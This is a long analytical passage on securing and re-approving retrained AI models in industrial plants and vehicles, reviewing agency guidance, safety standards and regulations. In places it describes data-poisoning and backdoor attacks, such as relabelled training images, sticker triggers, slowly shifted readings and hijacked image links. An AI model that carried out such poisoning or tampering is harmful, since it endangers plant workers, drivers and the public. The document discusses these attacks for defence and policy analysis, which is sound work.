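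In November 2026, the OT Cyber Coalition's *The Missing Pillar of AI Security* argued that US policy on AI security should make the ability to keep operating through disruption a central aim. The coalition represents the industry, and its report also calls for better security funding for operators with few resources. The report cites a finding that only 15 per cent of respondents could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours (The IT Nerd, 2026, *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*).

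The figure comes from an industrial security survey that SANS (2026) presented a week earlier. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that SANS asked 696 practitioners whether their critical processes could run safely in manual mode for that long without central control software. Another 34 per cent said they were partly capable, and 40 per cent didn't know. So the survey doesn't show that 85 per cent of plants would fail, and the many "don't know" answers may be the more worrying result.

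Losing all central control is also much worse than losing one model. If the ENEOS model failed, the plant could presumably go back to its ordinary control system, with operators entering the valve settings. The 15 per cent figure is more relevant to an intrusion that leaves operators unable to trust any of the plant's systems.

The security chiefs in the survey were more optimistic. All of those who answered expected their plants to keep running through a full compromise of the office network, though 62 per cent expected to rely temporarily on manual controls. The sample was small, and the scenario wasn't quite the same. But plant managers and frontline engineers and operators have to take part in only 58 per cent of the exercises these chiefs described, while office IT security has to take part in 83 per cent. In the main survey, 68 per cent of respondents said that losing one or two veteran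 employees would delay their response or create severe operational risk.

An earlier SANS survey, from 2023, found that 56 per cent of organisations had a documented and rehearsed plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. Having such a plan is easier than running a process by hand for two days, so the two figures don't show a decline. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds*, SANS now recommends testing these plans at least once a year with the operators who would run the plant manually.

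### The price of stopping

Every safeguard that can stop a car or a plant will sometimes stop it when nothing is wrong. Suppose a monitor checks a car ten times a second and orders a false stop once in a million checks. The car would stop unnecessarily about once every 28 hours of driving. A fleet of 4,488 cars driving day and night would make about 3,900 such stops a day. Some of the cars would brake suddenly on a clear motorway with traffic close behind.

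Designers can reduce false stops by making the protection less cautious. Nesti and colleagues kept the zones at the sides of their rover small because wider ones would have triggered many false stops in a corridor two metres across. They accepted the smaller margin because their network couldn't normally command more than 1 metre a second. If a retrained model were allowed to drive faster, they would have to reconsider the zones.

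Fallback is also less efficient. The ENEOS model used about 40 per cent less steam than manual control, so manual control would use roughly two-thirds more steam than the model. A manager who sees the higher steam bill every time the backup takes over has a reason to raise the switching point, or to turn the model back on before anyone has found the fault.

Adding the protections to an old site can be difficult too. John Strand, who owns a security company, told The IT Nerd that some old industrial systems can't be isolated from the rest of the network without serious operational problems. At those sites, a new barrier between the model and the controller could itself interrupt service.

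A system can also avoid every accident and still fail at its job. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) injected faults into simulated drives, and vehicles without run-time protection completed only 44 per cent of their missions. Some faults made a vehicle reach a required checkpoint late or skip it, even though it was driving safely. A monitor that also predicted whether the vehicle could finish its mission did better than one that checked only immediate driving risk.

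Stopping may not be the safe choice. A car that stops on a railway crossing because of a suspected fault is in more danger than one that keeps going. A generator that disconnects to avoid damage reduces supply to a grid that may already be short of power, and a waterworks that shuts down leaves its customers without water.

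## What does security guidance for industrial control require before deployment?

A plant has to settle many of these safeguards before it switches a model on, including which signal returns control to the old system, who may turn the model off and what the vendor must disclose. Since spring 2025, security agencies and standards bodies have published several documents relevant to these decisions. Most of their advice suits a first installation, and much less covers how to accept a retrained version of a model already running.

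### Four principles from nine agencies

In December 2025, CISA and eight partner agencies published the guidance that deals most directly with OT. It has four principles.

| Principle | Examples of the advice |
|---|---|
| Understand AI | Agree with the vendor who is responsible for what; train operators to check the model against other sensors or their own senses |
| Consider AI use in the OT domain | Ask whether established technology would do the job; control where plant data go; demand disclosure from vendors |
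| Establish governance and assurance | Test away from the live process; audit regularly; set thresholds for returning to non-AI control |
| Embed oversight and failsafe practices | Log inputs and outputs; add points where a person has to step in; plan how to bypass or replace the model |

Suppose the owner of the pressure vessel in the clogged-filter example follows this advice when buying a detector. The contract should state which AI features the product has, list its software components, say where the vendor hosts the models, and let the owner switch the AI features off. The agencies also want the vendor to tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take an inappropriate action. This goes further than the usual duty to report security flaws, because a model can give bad advice without any flaw that an intruder could use. Under this contract, if the vendor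 found that its latest version treated a pressure of 112 as normal, it would have to warn the owner. But the vendor has to find the problem first, and the agencies don't ask it to tell customers each time it retrains the model.

To control its data, an owner first needs to know where the training data are and who can read or change them, including vendor staff who connect remotely or from abroad. The agencies prefer designs in which the plant pushes readings out to the AI system, so the system needs no standing connection into the OT network. They also warn that a model can retain traces of readings that would otherwise lose their value quickly. An owner worried about this can forbid the vendor to train on the plant's data, but then the vendor can't adapt the detector to that plant.

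Testing should begin on equipment set aside for the purpose. Simple simulations are good enough early on because they let engineers try many versions quickly. Later tests should use more realistic systems, including real hardware connected to a simulated process. The model should move to the live plant for further testing only after these tests.

Once the model is running, the owner needs thresholds for returning to non-AI control, such as a minimum standard of performance or safety for the model's outputs. If the AI actively changes control logic, the agencies recommend points at which a person has to intervene. For the vessel, the system could require an operator to approve any set point above 108, or any change made while two gauges give conflicting readings.

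The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because such a model may invent a plausible but false answer. That reason doesn't apply to a small detector that has learned to accept high pressure as normal, so the warning doesn't settle whether a plant should trust it. For AI in general, the agencies say only that it may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently.

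The guidance itself requires nothing, because its disclaimer describes every action under it as voluntary and leaves existing legal duties unchanged. The agencies also admit that current international AI standards mostly fit office IT rather than operational technology (OT). They leave open whether tools for explaining a model's decisions would be adequate in a plant.

### What the guidance leaves out about retraining

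The agencies warn about drift and data poisoning. They also tell owners to keep updating and refining their models with new OT data, and to validate them in simulation before deployment. But the guidance doesn't specify what score a retrained model must reach, which earlier version to compare it with, or which cases it must still handle correctly.

Two plants could therefore follow the same advice and both say that they validated an update, but have very different evidence that their detectors work. One tests its retrained detector on 30 independent dangerous situations and the other on 3,000, and neither detector misses any. By the rule of three, the first test supports a miss rate below 1 in 10, and the second a rate below 1 in 1,000.

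The guidance includes a fictional purchase, the AI system that is meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. It has several numerical targets:

- 25 per cent less downtime
- 15 per cent lower maintenance costs
- a 10 per cent improvement in overall equipment effectiveness
- no more than 80 per cent of the network's bandwidth for collecting data

The guidance gives no figure for how many failures the model may miss. It requires only that detection be "reliable" and false alarms "rare". A retrained version could meet every numerical target and still miss all failures of one uncommon type.

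The agencies reasonably don't set a single pass mark, since a figure that suits a generator's maintenance schedule would be far too lenient for a chemical vessel. They tell owners to find out how often a model raises false alarms or misses real problems. But they could also have asked each owner to write down a limit for these errors before deployment and apply it to every later version.

The vessel's detector, which retrains every weekend, shows how much the existing advice would help.

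| Advice | What it would do for the vessel |
|---|---|
| Log the model's inputs and outputs | Keep the record that investigators would need after a burst |
| Keep a known good state to restore | Save the original detector, with its alarm line at 106 |
| Return to non-AI control when outputs get worse | Probably nothing, because one alarm a week looks healthy |
| Validate the retrained model | Nothing, if the test uses only last week's readings |
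| Set safe operating bounds that can reveal drift | Catch the rise, if the bounds stay fixed |

The last row is the most useful, but the agencies weaken it by adding that, as an operator's processes mature, software safety thresholds "can shift from setpoints to anomaly detection". They are presumably thinking of faults that no single limit can catch, and they don't suggest removing the hardware trip. But if the owner replaced a fixed software limit with a detector that retrains on recent data, the plant would lose the reference that showed the pressure was climbing.

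### Signing the data before every training

*AI Data Security* (2025) covers more about how bad data leads to a bad model. The US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote it with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages owners of critical infrastructure to review the guide.

Its central idea is that an organisation should be able to trace every item of training data. The owner keeps a database that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone rewrite old ones. Each original item has a digital signature, and anyone who changes an item signs the new version. Before a training run, the system checks the database's certificate. If the check fails, the engineers stop the run and audit the whole database. This procedure would have a good chance of stopping the update in the earlier scenario, where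 an intruder quietly changes labels on stored road images.

A signature on data, like one on a software release, doesn't prove that the contents are correct. If a contractor labels a stop sign as a speed limit and signs the label, the signature check passes. It also passes if an attacker reprograms a remote pressure sensor, because the database preserves the false reading unaltered.

Another attack targets image collections that are distributed as lists of web links. When a website's owner lets its address lapse, an attacker can buy the address and put different pictures at the old links. According to the NSA, an attacker can take over enough of one large collection to poison a model for as little as $60. An inexpensive defense is for the people who compile the list to include a hash of each picture, so that anyone who downloads a picture can discard it if the hash doesn't match. A vendor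 that starts from a public image collection should check these hashes even if its customers never see the data.

NSA is also clearer than the OT guidance about repeated training. It asks for data to be sanitised, by filtering out errors and suspicious items, before every process that adjusts a model's parameters. It also says that verification and validation are necessary each time new data or user feedback enters the model. This guidance covers a weekly retraining as well as the first one, but again sets no pass mark.

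The guidance recommends using anomaly detection to remove suspicious items before training, but this could also remove rare inputs that are critical to safety. A stop sign half hidden by a branch looks like an anomaly among thousands of clear ones, so an automatic filter might discard the image that would have kept the model from forgetting such signs. NSA also asks for representative data and attention to unusual cases, which suggests that a person should review what the filter removes.

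The guidance's rule for telling drift from poisoning is harder to defend. If a model's behaviour changes slowly, the agencies consider drift more likely, and if it changes abruptly, they suspect an attacker. But an attacker can change the data as slowly as a clogging filter does, as in Kravchik and colleagues' attack on a waterworks detector, and a backdoor may have no visible effect until its trigger appears. The rule may work against a clumsy attacker, but an engineer who relied on it could retrain the model on the data that a more careful attacker wanted it to learn.

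The agencies also suggest that developers add clean data to outnumber the poisoned items, though NSA limits this to cases with few poisoned items. Later in 2025, Souly and colleagues found that adding clean examples did little to protect language models during retraining. A model that reads signs might behave differently, but this defense looks less dependable than it did when the agencies wrote their advice.

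Retraining is not always the right response to drift. One cause NSA lists is a data field that changes from miles to kilometres. Retraining on the new numbers might restore the model's accuracy, but converting the units is the better repair, because a retrained model will lose accuracy again if someone later changes the field back to miles.

### What ETSI demands and what it only recommends

ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned this kind of advice into formal provisions, which it published in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223 (ETSI, 2025). In December it adopted a revised text as a European Standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025). National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards.

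The provisions changed little between the specification and the European Standard. One difference is that the specification listed outside documents, such as the information security standard ISO/IEC 27001, as necessary for applying it, while the European Standard lists them only as helpful reading, so an organisation can conform without them.

ETSI uses "shall" for a requirement and "should" for a recommendation. The choice of word matters a good deal for retraining.

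| Provision | Wording |
|---|---|
| Repeat the data checks when revising a model after user feedback or through continuous learning | Shall |
| Re-run evaluations on released models before using them | Shall |
| Publish hashes for model components supplied to others | Shall |
| Tell users before updating a model | Shall |
| Treat a major update as a new version and repeat security testing and evaluation | Should |
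| Help operators assess changes, for example through preview access | Should |
| Monitor performance for sudden or gradual changes that could affect security | Should |
| Make sure that a known good state can be restored | Should |

The recommendation to treat a major update as a new version comes closest to a re-acceptance test, but a developer can ignore it and still conform. ETSI also doesn't define "major". The vessel's alarm line moves by about 1 each weekend, which would probably not count as a major update, but it rises from 106 to 115 over ten weeks. Another provision requires developers to test every model they release, which arguably includes every update, but this testing is part of a security assessment. A security tester might look for ways to steal or manipulate the model and never test it on a half-hidden stop sign.

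Preview access would be especially valuable to a plant. If the vendor supplied each new version a month early, the owner could try it in shadow operation before deploying it. ETSI only recommends preview access, but an owner can ask for it in the contract.

The standard defines a developer as anyone who creates or adapts a model. Some owners may not expect this to include a plant that buys a detector and retrains it on its own readings. Such a plant is both a developer and an operator, so it is responsible for documenting and testing the model it changed. A small waterworks may have nobody on staff who can do this.

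CISA and its partners recommend this family of ETSI documents to infrastructure owners, although they also say that AI standards fit IT better than industrial control. ETSI's examples support this. ETSI's *A world first* (2026) describes an implementation guide whose listed cases include a customer chatbot, a hospital chatbot, fraud detection and legal research, none of which controls equipment such as a pump or a brake. The provisions on data and updates could still apply to control systems, but their owners would have to work out the details.

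### Is existing OT security enough?

Many industrial sites already use the ISA/IEC 62443 security framework. Microchip's *About ISA/IEC 62443* describes it as a series of about 800 pages that grew out of a committee of the International Society of Automation (ISA). ISAGCA, ISA's cybersecurity alliance, explains that applying the framework begins with a risk assessment. The site's engineers then divide the equipment into zones and define conduits, the permitted connections between zones.

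Scott Reynolds, a past president of ISA, says in Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* that sites following the series should have "little risk from embedded AI", meaning AI built into industrial products. He reasons that zones and conduits allow only communication the owner has explicitly approved, so the network blocks the embedded AI from connecting to the internet unless the owner has approved it. Lee Coffey of Rockwell Automation, which makes industrial control equipment, says in the same article that AI doesn't fundamentally change how companies should manage security.

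The argument is strong against the article's main concern, which is outsiders gaining access to a plant's data or systems through AI. The article cites an IBM study in which 13 per cent of organisations reported breaches involving their AI models or applications, and 97 per cent of those lacked proper AI access controls. Zones also make poisoning harder. If the office network has no approved connection to the plant's historian, an intruder there can't easily rewrite the readings used in next weekend's training.

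But controlling communication doesn't reveal a change in how an authorised model interprets its inputs. In the vessel example, the gauge sends readings to the historian, the detector trains on them, and the operator's screen shows the detector's alarms. The owner has approved all these connections. They carry the same kinds of message while the alarm line moves from 106 to 115, so a firewall has nothing to block. A sticker that triggers a backdoor reaches the model through camera images that the model has to read. A bad vendor update arrives through the conduit that the owner opened for updates.

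Lauren Blocker, also of Rockwell Automation, recommends that security teams look for unexpected changes to configurations and process variables, even when the change comes from an account with valid credentials. This might reveal an insider who replaced the model's file. It would help much less with scheduled retraining, because everyone expects the file to change and the change doesn't show which pressures the detector now accepts.

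ISA's *Industrial AI and Its Impact on Automation* is less reassuring than Reynolds. It describes machine learning as immature and poorly understood, with "no well-established assurance regime", and counts data poisoning among the new forms of attack. When ISA announced this position paper in November 2025, it nevertheless said that ISA/IEC 62443 had a key role in making AI systems secure and reliable (ISA, 2025). The paper doesn't explain which parts of the series an engineer should apply to training data, or how to use them to decide whether to accept a retrained model. ISAGCA's *ISA's New Position Paper Offers Stance on Industrial AI* calls for controls on drift, bias and manipulation from the start, but doesn't describe any.

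Reynolds is therefore right, but about a narrower question than his sentence suggests. Following the series well reduces the number of people who can tamper with a model, which is worth doing before buying a more specialised defence. People with approved access can still tamper with it, and honest mistakes such as the toy sign reader's billboard update can still happen.

### NIST's unfinished profile

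NIST has started work on a document that might fill some of these gaps. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a short concept note dated 7 April 2026, sets out the plan for a profile that will adapt NIST's general AI risk management framework to critical infrastructure. ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) mentions energy, water and transportation among the sectors the profile will address.

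The note includes a commitment to address rigorous testing, resistance to attack at every stage of a model's life, and systems that fail safely. In one example, a plant monitoring system can withstand adversarial inputs, and someone watches it for conditions "outside verified regions of validity". A region of validity is the range of conditions in which tests have shown that the model works. For the vessel's original detector, this might be pressures from 95 to 108 with a clean filter.

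This idea would help with drift, since an engineer could see that the process had left the tested range. It needs an addition for retraining, because the old tests no longer establish the verified region once the parameters change, even if the pressure, gauge and filter stay the same. The profile could tie each verified region to one version of the model, but Sheh and Stanley don't discuss updates in that detail. They ask engineers and regulators to tell NIST which existing policies need reinterpreting for AI and where practical guidance is missing.

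NIST does not appear to have released a public draft of the profile. In June 2026, it still listed only the concept note on its *AI Risk Management Framework* page and said it was revising the underlying framework. On its *Concept Note* page, NIST invites interested people to join a mailing list and an online discussion group.

Two related NIST projects are further along. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, describes a preliminary draft of a profile on cybersecurity and AI, which was open for comment until 30 January 2026 and includes the example of power grids that use AI to balance loads. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG reports that companion documents will include one on using and fine-tuning predictive AI. Because fine-tuning is a form of retraining, that document may be more relevant to a plant's detector than the critical infrastructure profile.

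### Failure routes against documents

The table compares how the documents address five ways a reading can go wrong. The ISA/IEC 62443 column shows how ISA and Reynolds apply the series to AI. "Advice" marks provisions that ETSI words with "should". Functional-safety standards, vehicle standards and binding law impose further duties.

| Route | CISA and partners | NSA | ETSI | ISA/IEC 62443 | NIST concept note | Still open |
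|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad data | Control access; have plant experts help select the data | Trace, sign and sanitise data before every training | Repeat data checks when revising the model | Limit who can reach the data | No specific step | How to spot a false reading from an approved sensor |
| Tampered model | Ask where the vendor hosts its models; test before use | Get assurances from the model's developer | Publish hashes; re-run evaluations | Block unapproved connections | Resist attack at every stage | How to find a trigger that no test contains |
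| Accidental regression | Validate in simulation | Validate whenever new data enter | Repeat security tests after a major update (advice) | No test of changed readings | Rigorous testing, with details to come | The pass mark, the cases to protect and the older version to compare with |
| Drift | Monitor, refine with new data, and set thresholds for leaving AI control | Monitor and retrain regularly | Monitor for gradual change (advice) | Controls for drift, not yet described | Watch for conditions outside the tested range | When retraining would hide a real fault |
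| Vendor update | Vendor reports signs of bad advice; owner can disable AI features | Ask for certification that the data contain no known compromise | Tell users beforehand; offer preview access (advice) | Allow only approved update routes | Better visibility across the supply chain | Whether the vendor must list changed readings and keep the old version available |

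## When must a retrained model be assessed again?

Voluntary security guidance mostly lets companies decide how to accept a retrained model. Safety standards and laws sometimes require more, though few mention retraining by name. Two invented cases show what they require. A carmaker has retrained the model that reads road signs for its driver assistance system, and a water company has retrained the model that sets the speed of a pump feeding its mains. Both retrained models are more accurate on average than the old ones, and both companies want to release them.

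### Why the older safety standards fit badly

IEC 61508, the standard behind the SIL grades, requires an impact analysis before anyone changes safety-related software. Engineers work out which parts of the program the change affects, then test those parts and whatever depends on them. This works for software made of written rules, but the water company can't list the situations in which a retrained model's new parameters will make the pump run at a different speed. Its engineers would have to assume that any situation might be affected.

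The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 says very little about AI. It advises against using AI to correct software faults at SIL 2 and above, but gives no method for assessing a learned controller or a model that reads signs.

ISO 26262, the equivalent standard for road vehicles, has its own grades, from A (lowest) to D. The grade depends on how badly a failure could hurt someone, how often the situation arises and how easily the driver can prevent the accident (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026, *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*). For example, a failure to detect stop signs would tend to get a higher grade because missing one could kill someone and the car meets them often.

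| How easily the driver can prevent the accident | Grade |
|---|---|
| Simply | B |
| Normally | C |
| With difficulty or not at all | D |

If the model only displays the sign on the dashboard, the carmaker might argue that the model needs no grade and that ordinary quality management is enough.

The larger problem is that these grades concern malfunctions, such as a failed memory chip or a coding mistake, but a sign reader can miss a half-hidden stop sign while carrying out every instruction correctly. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers dangers that arise when a system works as built but doesn't perform well enough for the situation. The manufacturer decides how much remaining risk is acceptable, sets matching targets for different types of scene, and tests the system against them.

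Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm give an example in which the two standards lead to different conclusions. A driver assistance system lets drivers take their hands off the wheel, but only on motorways. Its model mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the feature there. The error received no safety grade under ISO 26262, because the driver remained responsible, but the same estimates of harm and driver control called for a further risk assessment under ISO 21448.

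They then drafted requirements for the model, including no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving. Their example overall target was one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. At 100 km/h, ten hours is 1,000 kilometres, so other safeguards would have to stop 999 of every 1,000 false classifications from causing an event. If retraining doubled the error rate, the safeguards would have to stop 1,999 of every 2,000. These illustrative figures show why a carmaker can't reassess the model without also checking the assumptions about it in the rest of the car's design.

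Some ways of setting the acceptable risk under ISO 21448 could even favour a bad update. Under one principle, a system must be at least as good overall as the one it replaces. Under another, its benefits must outweigh any new risks. A retrained sign reader that fixed many minor errors might satisfy both even if it missed more stop signs. The separate targets for each type of scene are therefore important, provided one covers half-hidden stop signs.

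### What newer standards say about changes

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, covers AI in mass-produced vehicles and supplements the two older vehicle standards. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, it requires companies to approve any modified AI system again before returning it to operation. A retrained sign reader is a modified AI system, so the carmaker would have to approve it again even if the surrounding code had not changed.

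The document also covers the whole life of a dataset, including maintenance, and calls for developers to link every safety requirement to matching data requirements. If the sign reader must recognise stop signs behind branches, the link should lead to images of such signs. An engineer who deletes those images while refreshing the dataset would break the link, giving the team a chance to notice before the model forgets how to recognise those signs. This seems to be one of the more practical protections against accidental forgetting.

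But the carmaker follows ISO/PAS 8800 by choice or because a customer's contract requires it, and can give the new approval through its own safety process. The document doesn't require a government inspector to examine every new version.

UL 4600, the standard for autonomous products, is built around the safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a carmaker might claim that its driverless car misses fewer than one in 1,000 stop signs, and support the claim with tests of version 7 of its model. After retraining, the car no longer runs the model that was tested, so the company has to replace those tests or explain why they still apply. Researchers have worked on this problem since at least 2020, the date of a paper cited by Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues on judging software that replaces an older system and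 that people only think is better.

UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, measurements taken during use that can reveal when a claim no longer holds. The European Commission recently tested two possible indicators on a dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Time left before a collision scored 0.832. Both could help a carmaker notice that an update is causing dangerous driving. But both could miss a car running a stop sign at an empty junction, so the carmaker would also need to count missed signs.

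ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) is the most relevant document for the pump. It distinguishes AI inside a safety function from AI that runs equipment protected by a conventional safety function. The water company has the second arrangement if a separate pressure switch can stop the pump. TR 5469 also covers using AI to design safety functions.

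TR 5469 offers only guidance. Its successor, TS 22440, will contain requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to DIN, the German standards body. BSI, its British counterpart, says the series will also consider how security threats can affect an AI system's safety.

| Document | Edition and status |
|---|---|
| IEC 61508 | Second edition, 2010 |
| ISO 26262 | Second edition, 2018 |
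| ISO 21448 | First edition, 2022 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | First edition, December 2024; marked for revision in February 2026 |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, 2023 |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | January 2024, guidance only |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3, the worked examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026 |

### A risk profile for sign readers

*Autonomous Vehicle Risk Management Profile for Traffic Sign Recognition* (Carlton and Eshete, 2023) applies NIST's general AI risk framework to this case, for vehicles that can drive themselves at least some of the time. NIST hosts the document on its website but didn't write it. Carlton and Eshete label it version 0.0 and at one point call it a thesis, so it has no official force.

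The profile would help the carmaker organise the release of its retrained model. Model engineers validate the model's output, separate testing experts look for defects, and auditors check compliance with the law. Outside suppliers share their own risk assessments. The carmaker keeps an inventory that links to the training data and the model's source code, and updates it whenever something changes. If the new version started missing stop signs, investigators could use the inventory to find out which images it was trained on.

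Carlton and Eshete list eight kinds of adversary. One poisons the training data so that the system misidentifies signs. Another is the ordinary vandal, whose damaged signs could also contaminate the training data. A vandal needs no access to the carmaker's computers, because the fleet might photograph a defaced stop sign and a labeller might then mark it as something else.

The profile also notes that some owners may refuse an update that the law requires, a problem that testing the new version can't solve. Carlton and Eshete suggest that the manufacturer could disable other features in those cars. Until it does, the old and new sign readers will both be on the road, and the manufacturer has to know which cars have which.

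Much of the advice consists of organisational questions, such as whether everyone's responsibilities are clear. A company could answer yes to all of them and still release a model that misses more stop signs. The only federal rule in the profile's table of US requirements concerns protecting the people inside a vehicle. The other entries are international standards for sensor data and digital maps.

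### Who decides under the UN's vehicle rules

Much of the world, including the EU, the UK and Japan, uses type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) extends this system to software updates. It defines software as digital data and instructions, a definition broad enough to include a model's parameters.

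The carmaker first needs a certified system for managing updates. According to Intecs Solutions (2021), an engineering company, the approval authority examines the system and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. For each update, the carmaker must then assess whether the change affects anything the authority approved. The software that matters for an approval has its own identification number, and the carmaker must be able to show which versions that number covers. itemis, which sells tools for this work, notes that the same rules apply to updates installed in a workshop.

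If the retrained sign reader affects an approved system, the carmaker must go back to the authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one. If the carmaker concludes that the model doesn't affect one, it can record its reasons and release the update. The authority has checked the company's procedure, but it may never look at the retrained model. The company could easily conclude from a rise in average accuracy that the approval is unaffected.

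Regulation 156 sets no minimum accuracy for a model that reads road signs. It requires a car to return to its previous software or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails, but a model that installs correctly and then misreads stop signs wouldn't trigger this requirement.

GlobalAutoRegs summarises a document on AI in vehicles that takes a stricter view of retraining. The document says that regulated safety systems don't learn while on the road, and that retraining creates a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again before a controlled update under Regulation 156. This is a sensible reading of the rules, but it describes what should happen without settling how thoroughly a company must test the new version or who assesses it.

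Security is another weak point in vehicle rules. In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, written with support from the Dutch vehicle authority, Gao argues that the rules focus on the car and its parts and neglect threats placed in its surroundings, such as stickers on signs.

### The new UN regulation on automated driving

Self-driving vehicles will have their own rule, UN Regulation 185, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted on 24 June 2026. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect when that period ends in late January 2027.

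According to the meeting records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the regulation relies more on safety cases, manufacturers' safety management and reports from vehicles in use than on strict pass/fail tests. The authority would therefore presumably check whether a retrained driverless car's safety argument still holds, as well as whether the car passes a fixed course. This approach can cover far more situations than a short test, but the assessor must be able to tell when a company has reused evidence that no longer applies.

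Several countries are already asking for changes. The UK has found requirements in the text that lack instructions for assessing them. Japan wants the group to consider cars that use a single AI model for the whole driving task, because it can be hard to find out why such a model made a decision. Using a single model would also make an impact analysis even harder, since retraining could change how the car reads a sign and how it responds at once. GlobalAutoRegs reports that final drafts of the next amendments are due by January 2029. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, from the FIA, the international motoring federation, reasonably calls the rules a beginning and not a definitive validation of the technology.

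China's mandatory standard for automated driving applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN group that the country's rules would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. EU rules for fully automated vehicles already require manufacturers to document the vehicles' safety and run a safety management system.

### Release first, recall later in the United States

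In the United States, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, rather than seeking type approval. None of those standards sets a pass mark for recognising stop signs, so the carmaker can retrain its sign reader and install it on every car without asking NHTSA first.

NHTSA's main powers apply after a model is released. If the new model creates a safety defect, the company has to report it and provide a remedy, as Waymo did after its cars drove past school buses. NHTSA can investigate, and it can order a recall if the company refuses. This system lets manufacturers repair a fault quickly, but the public may be the first to encounter one that the company's tests missed.

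US policy may move somewhat closer to the UN approach. American officials helped write a parallel UN technical regulation, which also uses safety cases. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, notes that this regulation avoids a single performance threshold. NHTSA is also revising its voluntary guidance on automated driving, which may include chapters on safety cases and improvements after deployment. The comment period runs until at least 31 July 2027. Voluntary guidance won't stop a company from releasing a retrained model, but it could influence what investigators expect to find in the company's records.

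### The EU AI Act and the pump

The high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act include AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The pump model may or may not count as a safety component. The Act's 2024 text defines the term broadly enough to include a component whose failure endangers people or property. Low pressure in a water main can let contaminated groundwater in through leaks, so a bad pump controller might qualify. But the Act's introductory notes describe safety components in infrastructure as systems that protect it but aren't needed for it to function, such as water pressure monitoring. A model that runs the pump every day fits that description less well. The water company would need legal advice on this before it reached the question of retraining.

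If the model is high-risk, Article 15 requires suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. Where appropriate, the company must address data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained models and adversarial inputs. If the system keeps learning in use, the company must also address feedback loops, which the pump could easily create. If the model runs the pump too slowly, the pressure falls and less water comes out of people's taps. The meters then record lower demand, and the next version may learn to run the pump even more slowly.

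A new assessment is necessary after a "substantial modification". Leaving aside a change to the system's purpose, a modification is substantial only if both of these are true:

- the provider didn't plan for the change in the original assessment
- the change affects whether the system meets the Act's requirements

So retraining isn't automatically a substantial modification. The Act also says that changes to a continually learning system don't count if the provider described them, and the resulting performance, in the first assessment. Someone who retrains a model by hand each month might instead rely on the general definition, which excludes all planned changes. The Act's other requirements still apply in both cases, so a planned update that makes the pump unsafe is unlawful even if it doesn't trigger a new assessment.

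For critical infrastructure, the provider carries out the assessment itself, without an outside inspector, though government authorities can check later. If the water company substantially modifies a model it bought, it becomes the provider and takes over the assessment from the vendor.

A 2026 amendment delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. Systems in service before the duties begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design. It's unclear whether retraining the same network on new data would count as such a change. A cautious company might keep using an old model to avoid this uncertainty, even when an update would make the pump safer.

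Most of the Act doesn't apply directly to the carmaker's sign reader, because it is part of a vehicle. Instead, the EU has to take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes new vehicle rules. For now, the carmaker would look mainly to type approval and Regulation 156.

### Does US grid change control cover a model?

NERC writes the mandatory cybersecurity rules for the US power grid, called the NERC CIP standards. They don't apply to a drinking-water pump, but they might apply to a cooling pump at a very large power station if losing its control system could affect the grid within 15 minutes.

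The change-control standard, CIP-010, requires the owner of such a system to keep a record of its operating system, installed software, open network ports and security patches. Version 4 requires staff to authorise any change from that record, consider beforehand which security controls it could affect and verify afterwards that those controls still work. For the systems that matter most to the grid, mainly large control centres, staff must also test the change before deploying it.

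The standard doesn't mention trained models. If a vendor supplies retrained parameters as a new software version, the change clearly departs from the record. If the plant retrains the model itself, only a data file changes, and the software's version number stays the same, the owner could argue that nothing on the list has changed, though an auditor might disagree.

Even when CIP-010 applies, its checks cover security controls such as access restrictions and protection against malicious code. A retrained model could leave all of those intact while running the cooling pump too slowly. The rules would help the owner discover that someone had replaced the model without authorisation, but they don't require the owner to check whether an approved replacement makes good decisions.

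### Should regulators approve changes in advance?

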